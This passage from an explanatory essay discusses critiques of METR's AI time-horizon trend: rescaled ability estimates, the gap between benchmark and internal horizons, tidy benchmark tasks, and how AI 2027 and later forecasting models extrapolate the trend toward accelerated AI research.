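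Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially. They also estimated each model's ability on a scale that doesn't use hours, then rescaled the estimates to compare them with METR's horizons. The rescaled estimates matched METR's horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of a steady rise in ability, even if the conversion into hours is unreliable. Forecasters could reasonably extend that rise by two years and still have little idea how many hours the projected ability would correspond to.

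### Naam's comparison with real work

Year-long tasks look much further off if the forecast starts from real work. Naam found that benchmark horizons at 80% success were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. He estimated the benchmark horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Faisal puts the internal horizons at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

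Going from a 16-minute horizon to a 2,000-hour one, about a working year, takes almost 13 doublings. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, it would be nearly four years before agents could complete year-long tasks 80% of the time. Naam expects even slower progress, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts.

Much of this depends on the choice of 80%. We can see this by fitting METR's type of curve to the success rates that OpenAI published for delegated tasks, treating its two bands as tasks of 3 and 6 hours:

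| OpenAI's delegated tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 54 min | 2 h 21 min |
| 80% horizon | 13 min | 17 min |

The 80% horizon for October is close to Faisal's figure and has barely grown since March. But the 50% horizon more than doubled over the same period, with a doubling time of about five months, longer than METR's 3.6 months. A work week is about 17 times as long as the 50% horizon, roughly half the gap Naam finds at 80%.

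These 80% horizons are rough, because they lie well below the two-to-eight-hour range of the data. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 25 minutes. If the pattern is real, though, it counts against the compounding-errors explanation, under which the two horizons should rise together. It fits better with agents improving at most tasks but still being unable to do a sizable minority. Those tasks could need new subgoals or judgement, or be ones that nobody could complete. Researchers could also have produced the pattern by delegating harder work in October than in March.

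Naam's larger figures are less convincing. One of them, a 133-fold gap, comes from comparing OpenAI's internal horizon with an ECI-based estimate of 26.7 hours for the best models in September. METR's measured ratio would put the 80% horizon of a model with a 40-hour horizon at only 7 to 10 hours. The 33-fold gap is more reasonable because it comes from matching the benchmark estimate to the models in OpenAI's data, and it implies a horizon of about nine hours.

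### Tidy tasks

METR largely accepts the criticism that its tasks are too tidy, describing them as much cleaner than most valuable work, which often involves other people and can't be scored automatically. Agents did worse on its messier tasks, and their performance fell substantially when people judged the whole result instead of running a set of tests. Nguyen and Fithian also cite a study of a broad range of economically relevant tasks in which the time a task takes humans poorly predicted whether AI would succeed.

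Tidy benchmark tasks overstate time horizons, but they don't necessarily overstate how fast those horizons grow. If horizons on real work were always 33 times shorter, they would trail the benchmarks by five doublings, or 18 months, and grow at the same rate. METR found similar exponential trends in several other domains, even though the horizon lengths were very different, which supports this view. But the tasks in those domains also had to be scorable, so they may share the same bias.

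*How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) makes a related objection about training. At the time, only 14 of METR's tasks were in the range of lengths that mattered most for the best models, so solving one or two more could noticeably raise a model's horizon. Most of the 14 were cybersecurity challenges or machine-learning tasks, which developers train models to do for commercial reasons. METR has since added more tasks, which weakens the objection about small numbers. The objection about training still holds, and it fits the view that progress is fastest where developers can score results automatically.

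### How timeline models treat long tasks

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, has made the best-known use of METR's trend. One method behind its *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, extrapolated the trend until time horizons were long enough for AI to replace the best programmers at an AI company. The forecasters gave considerable weight to the possibility that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. One of their reasons was that going from one-month to two-month tasks may require fewer new skills than going from one day to two.

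If the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less, agents reach 2,000 hours in 16 months instead of 20. The total time for an endless series of such doublings is

$$\frac{3.6}{1-0.9} = 36 \text{ months}$$

so the horizon becomes infinite after three years. This sounds absurd, but it only means that length would no longer make tasks harder for agents, as in Cotra's account of projects that divide into tasks of a few weeks.

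The group's newer AI Futures Model, from December 2025, ties the growth of coding horizons to computing power and better algorithms rather than calendar time. Growth therefore slows if investment does, and speeds up if AI contributes more to research. The model treats research taste, which includes skill at choosing experiments, as a separate ability, so poor taste can delay the automation of research even if coding horizons keep growing. It does not represent decomposition separately. A forecaster who expected poor decomposition to cause a plateau would have to include this indirectly, by making later doublings of the coding horizon harder.

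Any effect of AI on the pace of research could soon matter more than the starting horizon. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's investigation of Anthropic found that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (interval 1.3 to 3 times). METR concluded that AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the increase, and it found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

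Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether it can compound depends partly on judgement. Suppose people spend a share *f* of research time on decisions that agents can't make well, and agents speed up everything else by a factor of *a*. Research as a whole then speeds up by a factor of

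$$\frac{1}{f + (1-f)/a}$$

If *f* is 30% and agents do the rest ten times as fast, research goes 2.7 times as fast. If they do the rest instantly, it still goes only 3.3 times as fast. A forecaster who expects a much larger speedup has to assume that agents will also take over most of those decisions.
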